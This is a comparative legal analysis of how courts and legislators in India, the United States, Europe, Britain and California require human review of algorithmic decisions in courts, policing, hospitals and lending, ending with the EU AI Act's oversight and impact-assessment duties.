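The Supreme Court of India's AI committee has drafted rules for the courts' own use of AI. It published them on 3 June 2026 and extended the consultation to 15 July (Supreme Court of India, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). They remain a draft, and the Chief Justice still described them as one on 1 October (PTI, *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges*, 2026). Even after adoption they would not bind every court at once, because each High Court would have to bring them into force separately (The Indian Express, *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*).

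The draft forbids courts from reaching any judgment, order or finding through an algorithm alone. It also prohibits scoring people for flight risk, risk of reoffending, bail or credibility as witnesses, and no authority could relax that ban. For permitted tools such as translation and legal research, a designated officer would supervise the system and could accept, change or reject its output. An official who made a plainly wrong decision could not blame an AI hallucination or the system's opacity.

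Other requirements in the draft are looser. An officer may skip checking an output if she records her reasons, and certified administrative tools are exempt from individual checks. The draft also creates a special remedy only for harm from prohibited uses, a gap that RMLNLU Law Review's *Justice, Algorithm and Missing Remedies* criticises. If an approved tool mistranslated a witness statement and a judge refused bail because of it, the accused could appeal in the ordinary way, since the draft preserves other remedies, but could not use the new complaint procedure. None of these rules would apply to police stations or ration offices.

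Indian judges are already answerable for what they take from AI. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* reports that Kerala's High Court bars the use of generative AI to draft judgments and requires a person to countersign every AI output. It also describes a Supreme Court ruling, *Gummadi Usha Rani v Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, about a trial court that had relied on precedents invented by AI. The Supreme Court classed this as misconduct, not as an ordinary mistake in deciding a case.

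### What a hearing is worth in American law

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the government to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. How much process someone is due generally depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical reports, and he argued that it should have given him an oral hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

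- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the decision about his benefits relied mainly on medical documents, he could respond in writing, and he could have a full hearing later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. Santoshi Kumari's family was much more like the recipients in *Goldberg* than like Eldridge.

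This test might not apply to a police risk flag. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the police had circulated a leaflet naming a man as an active shoplifter, though no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty. A flag that only adds someone to a list, or sends a patrol car down her street, would probably not give her a right to a hearing either. The same is probably true of a score that decides between prosecution and rehabilitation, as Durham's did, because American suspects generally have no entitlement to avoid prosecution. The Fourth Amendment governs stops and arrests, and requires grounds for suspicion.

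Suppose instead that a city imposes a six-month night curfew on everyone its software rates "high". That plainly restricts liberty. If the score performs like the one in the earlier table, 280 of the 700 people rated "high" would not have reoffended even without the curfew. How many of these 280 curfews a hearing would prevent depends on why the score was wrong. Say that 40 of the 280 people have someone else's offence on their file, or an arrest that the police dropped. They could prove this if they saw the file. The other 240 have accurate files. Nobody can prove in advance that they will not reoffend, although a few might persuade an official with facts that the file lacks, such as a new job.

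At two hours each, 700 hearings would take 1,400 hours of staff time. A court would probably require at least a notice, access to the file and a hearing to spare 40 people, and perhaps some of the others, six months of curfew. It would not necessarily require a person to produce the rating. If an automated comparison with court records caught the same 40 mistakes for less money, the *Mathews* factors would favour the comparison. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test leaves out the dignity of taking part in a decision about oneself. His objection matters more now that software can catch some of the errors, because dignity may become the main reason to keep the hearing.

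### Scores that people could not examine

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a questionnaire and criminal records. The judge mentioned the high scores when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated the weighting of the answers as a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how his scores had been calculated.

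In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge did not violate due process by considering a risk score from a program whose method was secret. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the program, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must explain what else supports the sentence. The report that presents the score must also warn the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had validated the program for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

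Houston's school district used a private company's software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. The company kept its code secret, so no teacher could recalculate a score. The district did not promptly correct mistakes either, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the due process claim go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He rejected the argument that the software was too irrational to use at all. The case then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. Because of the settlement, the ruling is weaker authority than people sometimes suggest. It concerned jobs, which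 American law protects as property, but a person facing prison can hardly be entitled to less protection.

The Wisconsin judges relied on the sentencing judge to make up for the secrecy of the method. But a judge who sees a "high" score before she begins may choose a longer sentence because of it, then give written reasons that do not mention it. An appeal court could not detect the score's influence from those reasons. The Houston ruling depended less on anyone's state of mind, because the test was whether the affected person could find an error. The Indian draft rules would avoid the problem by keeping a score like Loomis's out of court entirely.

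### European limits on the system and the reviewer

In surveillance cases, European courts have treated unchecked human discretion, as well as unchecked software, as a danger to liberty. They therefore look for rules that bind both the software and the officer who acts on its output.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the directive on passenger records. Airlines send booking data to a national unit, whose software compares passengers with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria". Verfassungsblog describes these criteria as abstract profiles that investigators build from past and current cases to find suspects the police do not yet know. An official examines each match before passing it on. A Belgian human rights group argued that the system violated the rights to privacy and data protection.

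The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but read it narrowly. According to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the software had produced a fairly substantial number of false positives in 2018 and 2019, so the system's suitability depended essentially on the human check. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also verify that the automated processing did not discriminate. According to Verfassungsblog, they must document their work, which also allows the unit to monitor itself.

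The judgment also barred the units from using self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. Rotenberg (2022) quotes the court's explanation that, given the opacity of AI, "it might be impossible to understand the reason" for a match. A reviewer who does not know why the software picked out a passenger has nothing specific to check. The passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judges must be able to see the grounds and the evidence. She must be able to see them too, unless state security is at stake.

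This is the most developed account of human review in any of these constitutional cases. It gives the reviewer a question and a standard for answering it, and it keeps the machine simple enough to question. But it doesn't specify how long a reviewer should spend on a match, or how many wrong matches she must catch for the system to remain lawful. These omissions are serious because the court relied on the review to justify screening every passenger on flights into and out of the Union.

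Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set limits at an earlier stage, when police analyse data. On 16 February 2023 it ruled on laws that allowed police in Hesse and Hamburg to link their databases and analyse them automatically. Hesse was using software from the American company Palantir. The court accepted that such analysis can be legitimate, but observed that it can generate new information about people, including those who appear in a file only as a witness or victim. The more data the police may combine and the more powerful the method, the stronger the grounds they need. For the most intrusive analysis, the law must require an identifiable danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. Both states had allowed far-reaching analysis on much weaker grounds, so the court held the provisions unconstitutional. It also warned that self-learning systems can depart from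 what people programmed and become so hard to trace that the state loses control of them. An officer ran each search, but this safeguard was not enough because the laws gave officers too much freedom to decide when to search.

Discretion was also the deciding issue in the British challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. Holgate and Farbey (2026) found that the policy did not give officers a discretion so broad that its scope depended on their will instead of on the law. Police may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and infrastructure, or on specific intelligence about a wanted person's whereabouts. Analysts identify crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons with 200-metre sides. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate,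 is in the top quarter for the local police command. Each operation needs a senior officer's written approval, which the officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would do. The commander on the ground can stop the operation at any time.

The claimants' expert calculated that the hotspot rule would still permit cameras in 85% of the Metropolitan Police's area, but the judges refused to admit his reports. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the breadth of a power does not settle whether it is arbitrary. This is a sound answer to the question before the court, but it means the police can satisfy the test with precise rules that permit a great deal. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that their narrow case left significant questions open.

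Under the policy, after the software finds a match, an officer compares the two images and considers what might have caused an error. An alert must not lead automatically to a stop, and is not by itself enough for an arrest or a search. But officers are generally expected to approach the person, which weakens the check. Of the 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, four led to no contact with the police. Even if an officer spotted the mistake in all four, the other eight people still had to deal with the police.

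False alerts had become rare by then. They made up 2.1% of all alerts in roughly the first eight months of 2024, compared with 208 of the 290 that an officer reviewed in *Bridges*. Shaun Thompson's experience shows what a false alert can still involve. The officers who stopped him already rightly doubted that he was the man on the watchlist, but their judgment did not spare him questioning or the threat of arrest. No court has ruled on that encounter, which happened under an earlier policy, and the police paid Thompson to settle that part of the claim.

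The law may soon change. Thompson said he would appeal, according to Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case*. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reported in May that the government was preparing a new legal framework.

### The right to life in a hospital

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's life. In *Calvelli and Ciglio v Italy* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that under Article 2 states must make public and private hospitals take appropriate measures to protect patients. States must also have an independent system that can establish why a patient died in medical care and hold those responsible to account.

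The court has kept the first of these duties narrow. *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v Portugal* (2017) concerned a man who returned to hospital with violent headaches soon after an operation on his nose in 1997. Doctors first put his symptoms down to psychological problems, and a different team then diagnosed bacterial meningitis. He died about three months later, after further complications. The court held that the state is not normally responsible for a death resulting from a misjudgment or poor coordination between doctors if it has properly regulated the hospital. Responsibility requires something worse, such as a knowing refusal of life-saving emergency treatment, or a systemic failure that the authorities knew or should have known about. Portugal still violated Article 2, because its courts and disciplinary bodies took far too long to examine what had happened.

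In *Paschim Banga Khet Mazdoor Samity v State of West Bengal* (1996), India's Supreme Court held that a public hospital's failure to give timely emergency treatment violates the right to life under Article 21. Several government hospitals had turned away a man with serious head injuries for lack of a bed or equipment, and the court awarded compensation. Complaints about the quality of treatment usually go through negligence law instead, where the standard is the skill of an ordinary competent practitioner, as the court restated in *Jacob Mathew v State of Punjab* (2005).

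None of these judgments specifies who, or what, must make a diagnosis. Suppose a public hospital's software clears a mammogram that shows an early tumour, and no radiologist looks at it. That one miss would probably not breach Article 2 of the Convention, any more than the missed meningitis did. It would be different if the health authorities had let hospitals keep using the software after repeated reports that it overlooked tumours in dense breast tissue. But the failure would then be in the testing and supervision, and it would be just as serious if a radiologist had been signing every result without time to look at the images.

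Negligence law comes closer to requiring a human, but only while the medical profession itself requires one. If competent radiologists would not let software clear a scan alone, a hospital that does so risks liability. Once good evidence shows that the software misses fewer cancers alone than with a doctor, the same standard could count against involving the doctor. A patient who wants a human opinion for its own sake would do better to rely on her rights to be told about her options and to refuse consent. Those rights protect her choice even when it is medically worse.

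Under the stricter duty to investigate a death, an inquiry must be able to find out which version of the software read the scan, what it reported, who set the threshold for flagging a case and what the hospital knew about the tool's mistakes. If the supplier keeps that information secret, or the hospital never recorded it, the state may be unable to explain the death, which would be a problem under Article 2 even if the diagnosis had been reasonable.

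## When a person's part in a decision counts in data protection law

The constitutional guarantees of life and liberty offer little protection to someone whom a private lender refuses a loan, but data protection law offers more because the lender uses the applicant's personal data to decide. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. Lenders, scoring agencies and courts have argued since then about how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as one made by software alone.

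### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 covers a decision about an individual if it is based solely on automated processing and either has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as her health or reliability. Stopping a state benefit has legal effects. Refusing a loan usually does not change the applicant's legal rights, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

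A lender may still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the lender must let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A decision made by software alone may use health data or other sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital that let software clear mammograms without a radiologist would probably need one or the other.

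Police work falls under a separate EU directive from 2016. It bans solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. The ban would cover sending suspects to prosecution based on a risk score, with no officer involved, but it does not cover mapping where burglaries are likely, because that involves no decision about an individual.

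If software alone refuses an applicant, she can therefore demand that a person review her case afterwards. But if an underwriter took a real part in the refusal, Article 22 does not apply and gives her no right to that review. A lender that wants to avoid reviewing refusals thus has a reason to have an employee look at the software's result and to call the refusal the employee's decision. The woman who missed four payments during a long hospital stay could then end up worse off than if the lender had admitted that its software decides, because the employee might never ask about the hospital stay and the lender could still tell her that a person had already considered her case.

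Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, which is a different role from the overseer's under Article 14 of the AI Act. Even a clerk who approves everything is in the loop, so data protection law needs a stricter test than whether a person is present.

### The token reviewer

European data protection regulators set out such a test in joint guidelines first adopted in 2017. A reviewer counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without any actual influence on them, her involvement is a token gesture and the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines set similar requirements for anyone who handles a later complaint, who must also consider any new information the applicant has sent.

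A bank can prove authority and competence with a job description and a training record, but influence is harder to prove. Suppose an underwriter with full authority has to review 240 of the software's refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her two minutes for each. If she confirms all 240, she may have agreed with every one or read none of them. Under the guidelines, organisations should record how far people are involved and at what stage, but the guidelines set no minimum time and no expected rate of overrides. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself. It offers this as practical advice and says expressly that it is not interpreting the law.

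In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber owed several drivers an explanation of the automated decisions to close their accounts. Uber had closed the accounts after its systems flagged signs of fraud. It maintained that people had made the decisions, because staff in its risk team in Kraków investigated the cases and two of them had to agree before closing an account permanently. A lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges did not, because Uber had failed to show what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and the drivers had had no chance to talk to them. On that evidence, the judges considered the human part little more than symbolic. In a companion case, they also treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings at Ola, another ride-hailing company, as automated decisions.

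These rulings depend on what Uber failed to prove, so a company with the same arrangement but better records might win. But the Amsterdam court was right to put the burden of proof on Uber, because a driver in London cannot see whether staff in a Kraków office actually considered his case.

### When the score is already the decision

Another company's software may also have in effect made the decision before it reaches the underwriter. SCHUFA is a private company that supplies German lenders with credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and added that its customers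 made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision, because "decision" has a broad meaning that includes the result of such a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the score's effect on the applicant, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Article 22 therefore covers the score whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, which binds the company even if the applicant never invokes it.

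Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, because it would not have counted as making a decision. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judges reached this result without asking what any bank employee did. If refusals follow low scores almost without exception, an underwriter's signature on each refusal does not take the score outside Article 22. A court can therefore look at what happens to people with low scores instead of trying to work out whether the two-minute reviewer was paying attention. But the judges did not quantify "strongly". A bank that refuses 980 of every 1,000 applicants below the cut-off is plainly covered. If it checked their incomes and lent to 300 of them, the agency would have a decent argument that its score no longer determines the outcome. As Verfassungsblog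 (2023) points out, the court relied on a factual finding about how lenders use the scores. An agency can dispute that finding in the next case, so evidence of how loan officers behave matters legally as well as practically.

Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, advises clients of the law firm Bird & Bird that the duty to comply now falls on the agency as well as the lender. The agency therefore needs one of the exceptions, but it usually has no contract with the applicant. The Wiesbaden court thought only one provision of German law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and seriously doubted whether that provision was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if it had no valid legal basis.

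A person at the agency can delete a false entry and recalculate a score, but cannot grant a loan. The woman with the hospital stay needs someone at the bank to reconsider the refusal, and Article 22 entitles her to that only if the refusal was also solely automated.

### What the applicant can find out

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing as too weak. The scoring company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made the assessment. It told CK that it had given socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her a proper explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the company had already explained enough, although it had given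 CK no further information since the ruling.

When CK went to court again, the court's expert thought that she needed the mathematical formula, the value that the company had given her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead gave her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise or intelligible, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

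Suppose the bank's cut-off is 600, and the woman with the hospital stay scored 570 but would have scored 640 without the four missed payments. If she is told this, she knows to send the bank a letter from the hospital. But a different postcode might also have lifted her above 600, and a company that chooses which comparison to give her can leave out one that would embarrass it. The company's duty to make clear which data it used gives her some protection, because she should at least learn that it used her postcode.

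Companies also cannot withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. They must give the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs secrecy against the applicant's rights in that case. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this requirement. Eric Loomis, who was sentenced in Wisconsin with the help of a secret formula, had no comparable procedure.

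| | After *SCHUFA* | After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring agency | Needs a legal exception for a score on which lenders draw strongly | Must explain such a score in plain terms, and give any claimed trade secrets to a regulator or court |
| Bank | Cannot treat a bought-in score as mere preparation for its own decision | Must explain its own automated refusals intelligibly |
| Refused applicant | Has rights against the agency, and against the bank too if its refusal was solely automated | Can learn which of her data the company used and why she was refused, before she contests the result |

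### A wider right for borrowers, and a proposal to loosen Article 22

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* still covers only people who face a solely automated decision, so a borrower can lose it if an underwriter does genuine work on the decision. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive closes much of this gap for borrowers. It required member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. A consumer can demand human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness *involves* automated processing, even if a person made the final decision, so a lender can't avoid this rule by adding a token reviewer. The lender must clearly explain the assessment to her, listen to her point of view and, if she asks, review both the assessment and the decision.

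The directive covers most unsecured consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If the woman with the hospital stay wanted a mortgage, she would have to rely on Article 22 or on other national rules. The directive also does not specify what the reviewer must know or consider. A bank might assign a reviewer who only runs the same model again, at least until a regulator or court objected.

Under Article 22's contract exception, regulators do not consider automation "necessary" if the organisation could achieve the same end effectively in a less intrusive way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening this rule in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, to allow solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a person could have made them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company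 could then justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. This is a fair reading of the proposal, although applicants would have kept their right to human intervention afterwards.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were unreceptive to the idea. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, the digital rights network where Domínguez de Olazábal works, found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a later draft restated the right in a recital, part of a law's explanatory preamble. The governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has adopted its own position,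 as the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explained in late November. Article 22 applies as it stands until both institutions agree on a text.

### British and Californian definitions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on which arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

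The Act does not define what the reviewer must do. Britain's data protection regulator is more specific in its guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. This test is close to the European regulators' and has the same problem with the underwriter who could disagree but never does.

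The Act also changes the legal consequences of making a decision without meaningful human involvement. The general ban now applies only to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, a British lender may let software refuse applicants without human review, provided that it informs them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The lender no longer needs a token reviewer to escape a ban, though it would still avoid having to provide those safeguards if the regulator accepted a reviewer's involvement as meaningful. British courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, so an applicant in Britain cannot be sure of having the same rights against the scoring agency as an applicant in the EU.

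California's privacy agency has written the most exact definition of human involvement. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which happens when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The second requirement covers what the reviewer does and not only what she is able to do, so the underwriter with 240 files would struggle to meet it.

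Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people, explain the technology's logic on request and generally let people opt out. A business may refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. Earlier drafts also covered software that played a substantial part in a human's decision, but the agency dropped this in 2025. As a result, the rules give a Californian no rights when a conscientious reviewer makes the decision, even if a score strongly influences it. A European borrower in the same position can use the Consumer Credit Directive.

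The definition may also matter least in lending, because California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal laws on financial privacy and credit reporting already govern. A separate federal law requires creditors to give applicants the main reasons for refusing them credit, but it does not entitle applicants to have a person reconsider the decision.

### The gap in India

Indian law has no equivalent of Article 22. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 gives people rights to obtain a summary of their data, to have the data corrected or erased, and to complain. An organisation likely to use someone's data for a decision affecting that person must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. This duty would help a borrower whose file contains another person's default, but it would do much less for the woman with the hospital stay, because she did miss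 the four payments. The Act does not entitle her to learn how the score was calculated or to explain herself to someone who could change the result.

The government's rules of November 2025, which phase in most duties over 18 months, require organisations that the government designates as "significant" to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. These checks could find faults that no individual would notice, but they do not give a refused applicant a person to talk to. The Act protects people even less against the state, because they have the right to see and correct their data only if they consented to its use, and public bodies can often use data without consent.

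## What the EU AI Act requires of those who supply and use high-risk systems

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a loan applicant rights after software has refused her. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates what happens earlier, when a company builds the software and a bank starts using it. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Both have human oversight duties if the system is classed as high-risk, which includes most credit scoring, most diagnostic software and many police tools that assess individuals. In July 2026 the EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for credit and police systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for diagnostic software.

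### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The July amendments did not change this article, and the current text is on the *Article 14* page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A credit model that shows an underwriter only the word "refuse" would probably not meet this requirement, because she would have nothing to check. The Act does not define "effectively", and lawyers disagree about how much oversight is required.

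Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It covers the system's intended use and any misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, which arguably includes underwriters approving every refusal without reading it. Oversight is especially meant for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. A provider therefore cannot excuse a badly inaccurate model on the grounds that a person checks it. This aim of reducing harm is narrower than what many people want from human control, and it does not entitle the woman with the hospital stay to a hearing.

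Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build a measure into the system, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could program the credit model to hold back every refusal until an underwriter has opened the applicant's file. Or it could state in the instructions that underwriters must open the file, and leave the bank to enforce this. The Act permits either approach, but busy underwriters would find the software lock much harder to ignore.

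Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". At the bank, the five items would mean roughly this:

- **Understand and monitor the system.** The underwriter knows that the model cannot distinguish illness from unwillingness to pay, and can see when refusals suddenly double.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** This matters most when the score is a recommendation for her own decision.
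- **Interpret the output correctly.** She knows what chance of default a score of 570 represents, and has some means of finding out what lowered it.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output.** She can lend to an applicant below the cut-off, or decide not to use the score at all.
- **Intervene or stop the system.** She can halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, and it comes to rest in a safe state.

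The stop button makes most sense for machinery. A radiologist who switches off faulty diagnostic software can still read the scans herself. If an underwriter halts a credit model, the applications wait in a queue, which is safe for the bank but might make an applicant lose the house she wanted to buy.

All five items describe what an overseer must be *able* to do. If a bank's underwriters could override the model but never did, that alone would not prove the provider had breached Article 14.

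Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes face-matching cameras like those in *Bridges*. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches, and each checker working alone would wrongly confirm 20. About four would get past both checkers if their mistakes were unrelated, but all 20 would if the same lookalikes fooled both. Shared mistakes are likely, because the software picks out people who resemble someone on the watchlist.

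EU or national law can remove the requirement for a second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate, although these are the fields in which a false match can most easily deprive someone of their liberty. Article 26 still requires police who search recorded footage for a suspect to get authorisation from a court or a similar authority, at the latest within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from facts directly linked to the offence. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the match.

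### How the Act divides the work

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe the oversight measures from Article 14.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, here the bank. The bank must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, a duty it can satisfy by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it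 must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

Giving one person both competence and authority partly closes the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which one person understands the system and another has the power to act. But the Act doesn't make the overseer answerable for the result or specify how much time she needs. Suppose the provider writes in its instructions only that "a qualified person should review refusals". The bank trains an underwriter, gives her full authority and sends her 240 refusals a day. A regulator could argue that she lacks the necessary support, but the bank could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources. If the instructions had called for ten minutes per file and a look at the applicant's bank statements, the bank would clearly be in breach. What the bank must do therefore depends largely on how specific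 the instructions are, and a provider that wants to sell to banks has a commercial reason to keep them vague.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a suspect whose trial begins a year after the police used the system. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial law requires.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amending law, relaxed a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter training requirement in Article 26 still covers the underwriter who oversees the model, but not her manager, who may decide how many files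 she gets.

A deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A bank that used a general chatbot to judge loan applications would therefore have to meet Article 14 itself. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help, for instance by disclosing known limitations, but the amended Act excuses a developer that clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank would then have to design oversight for a model it may know very little about.

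Providers that breach Article 14 and deployers that breach Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities, including the police.

### Assessing the effects on rights, and explaining decisions

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, these deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. Article 27 requires them to describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect and what harm those people could suffer. They must also describe how they will carry out human oversight and what they will do if the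 harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

At this point, the bank would have to write down how its underwriters will check refusals. An honest entry of "one person, two minutes per file" would at least show the bank's management and the regulator how brief the checks are. But the bank only has to notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. It does not need approval before it starts using the system.

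The Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments on 16 November 2026. Deployers will have to use the final version, and the public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The Commission has invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Under the July amendments, deployers can refer to or copy relevant parts of the impact assessment they already do under data protection law. This avoids duplication, although that assessment may contain little about equality or the overseer.

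*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Law and Technology, argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard, so national authorities may require more rigorous scrutiny from public-sector deployers, but that providers' duties are fully harmonised. If this is right, a member state could make its police publish how many wrong ratings their officers caught, but could not require the software's provider to add a design feature.

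The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

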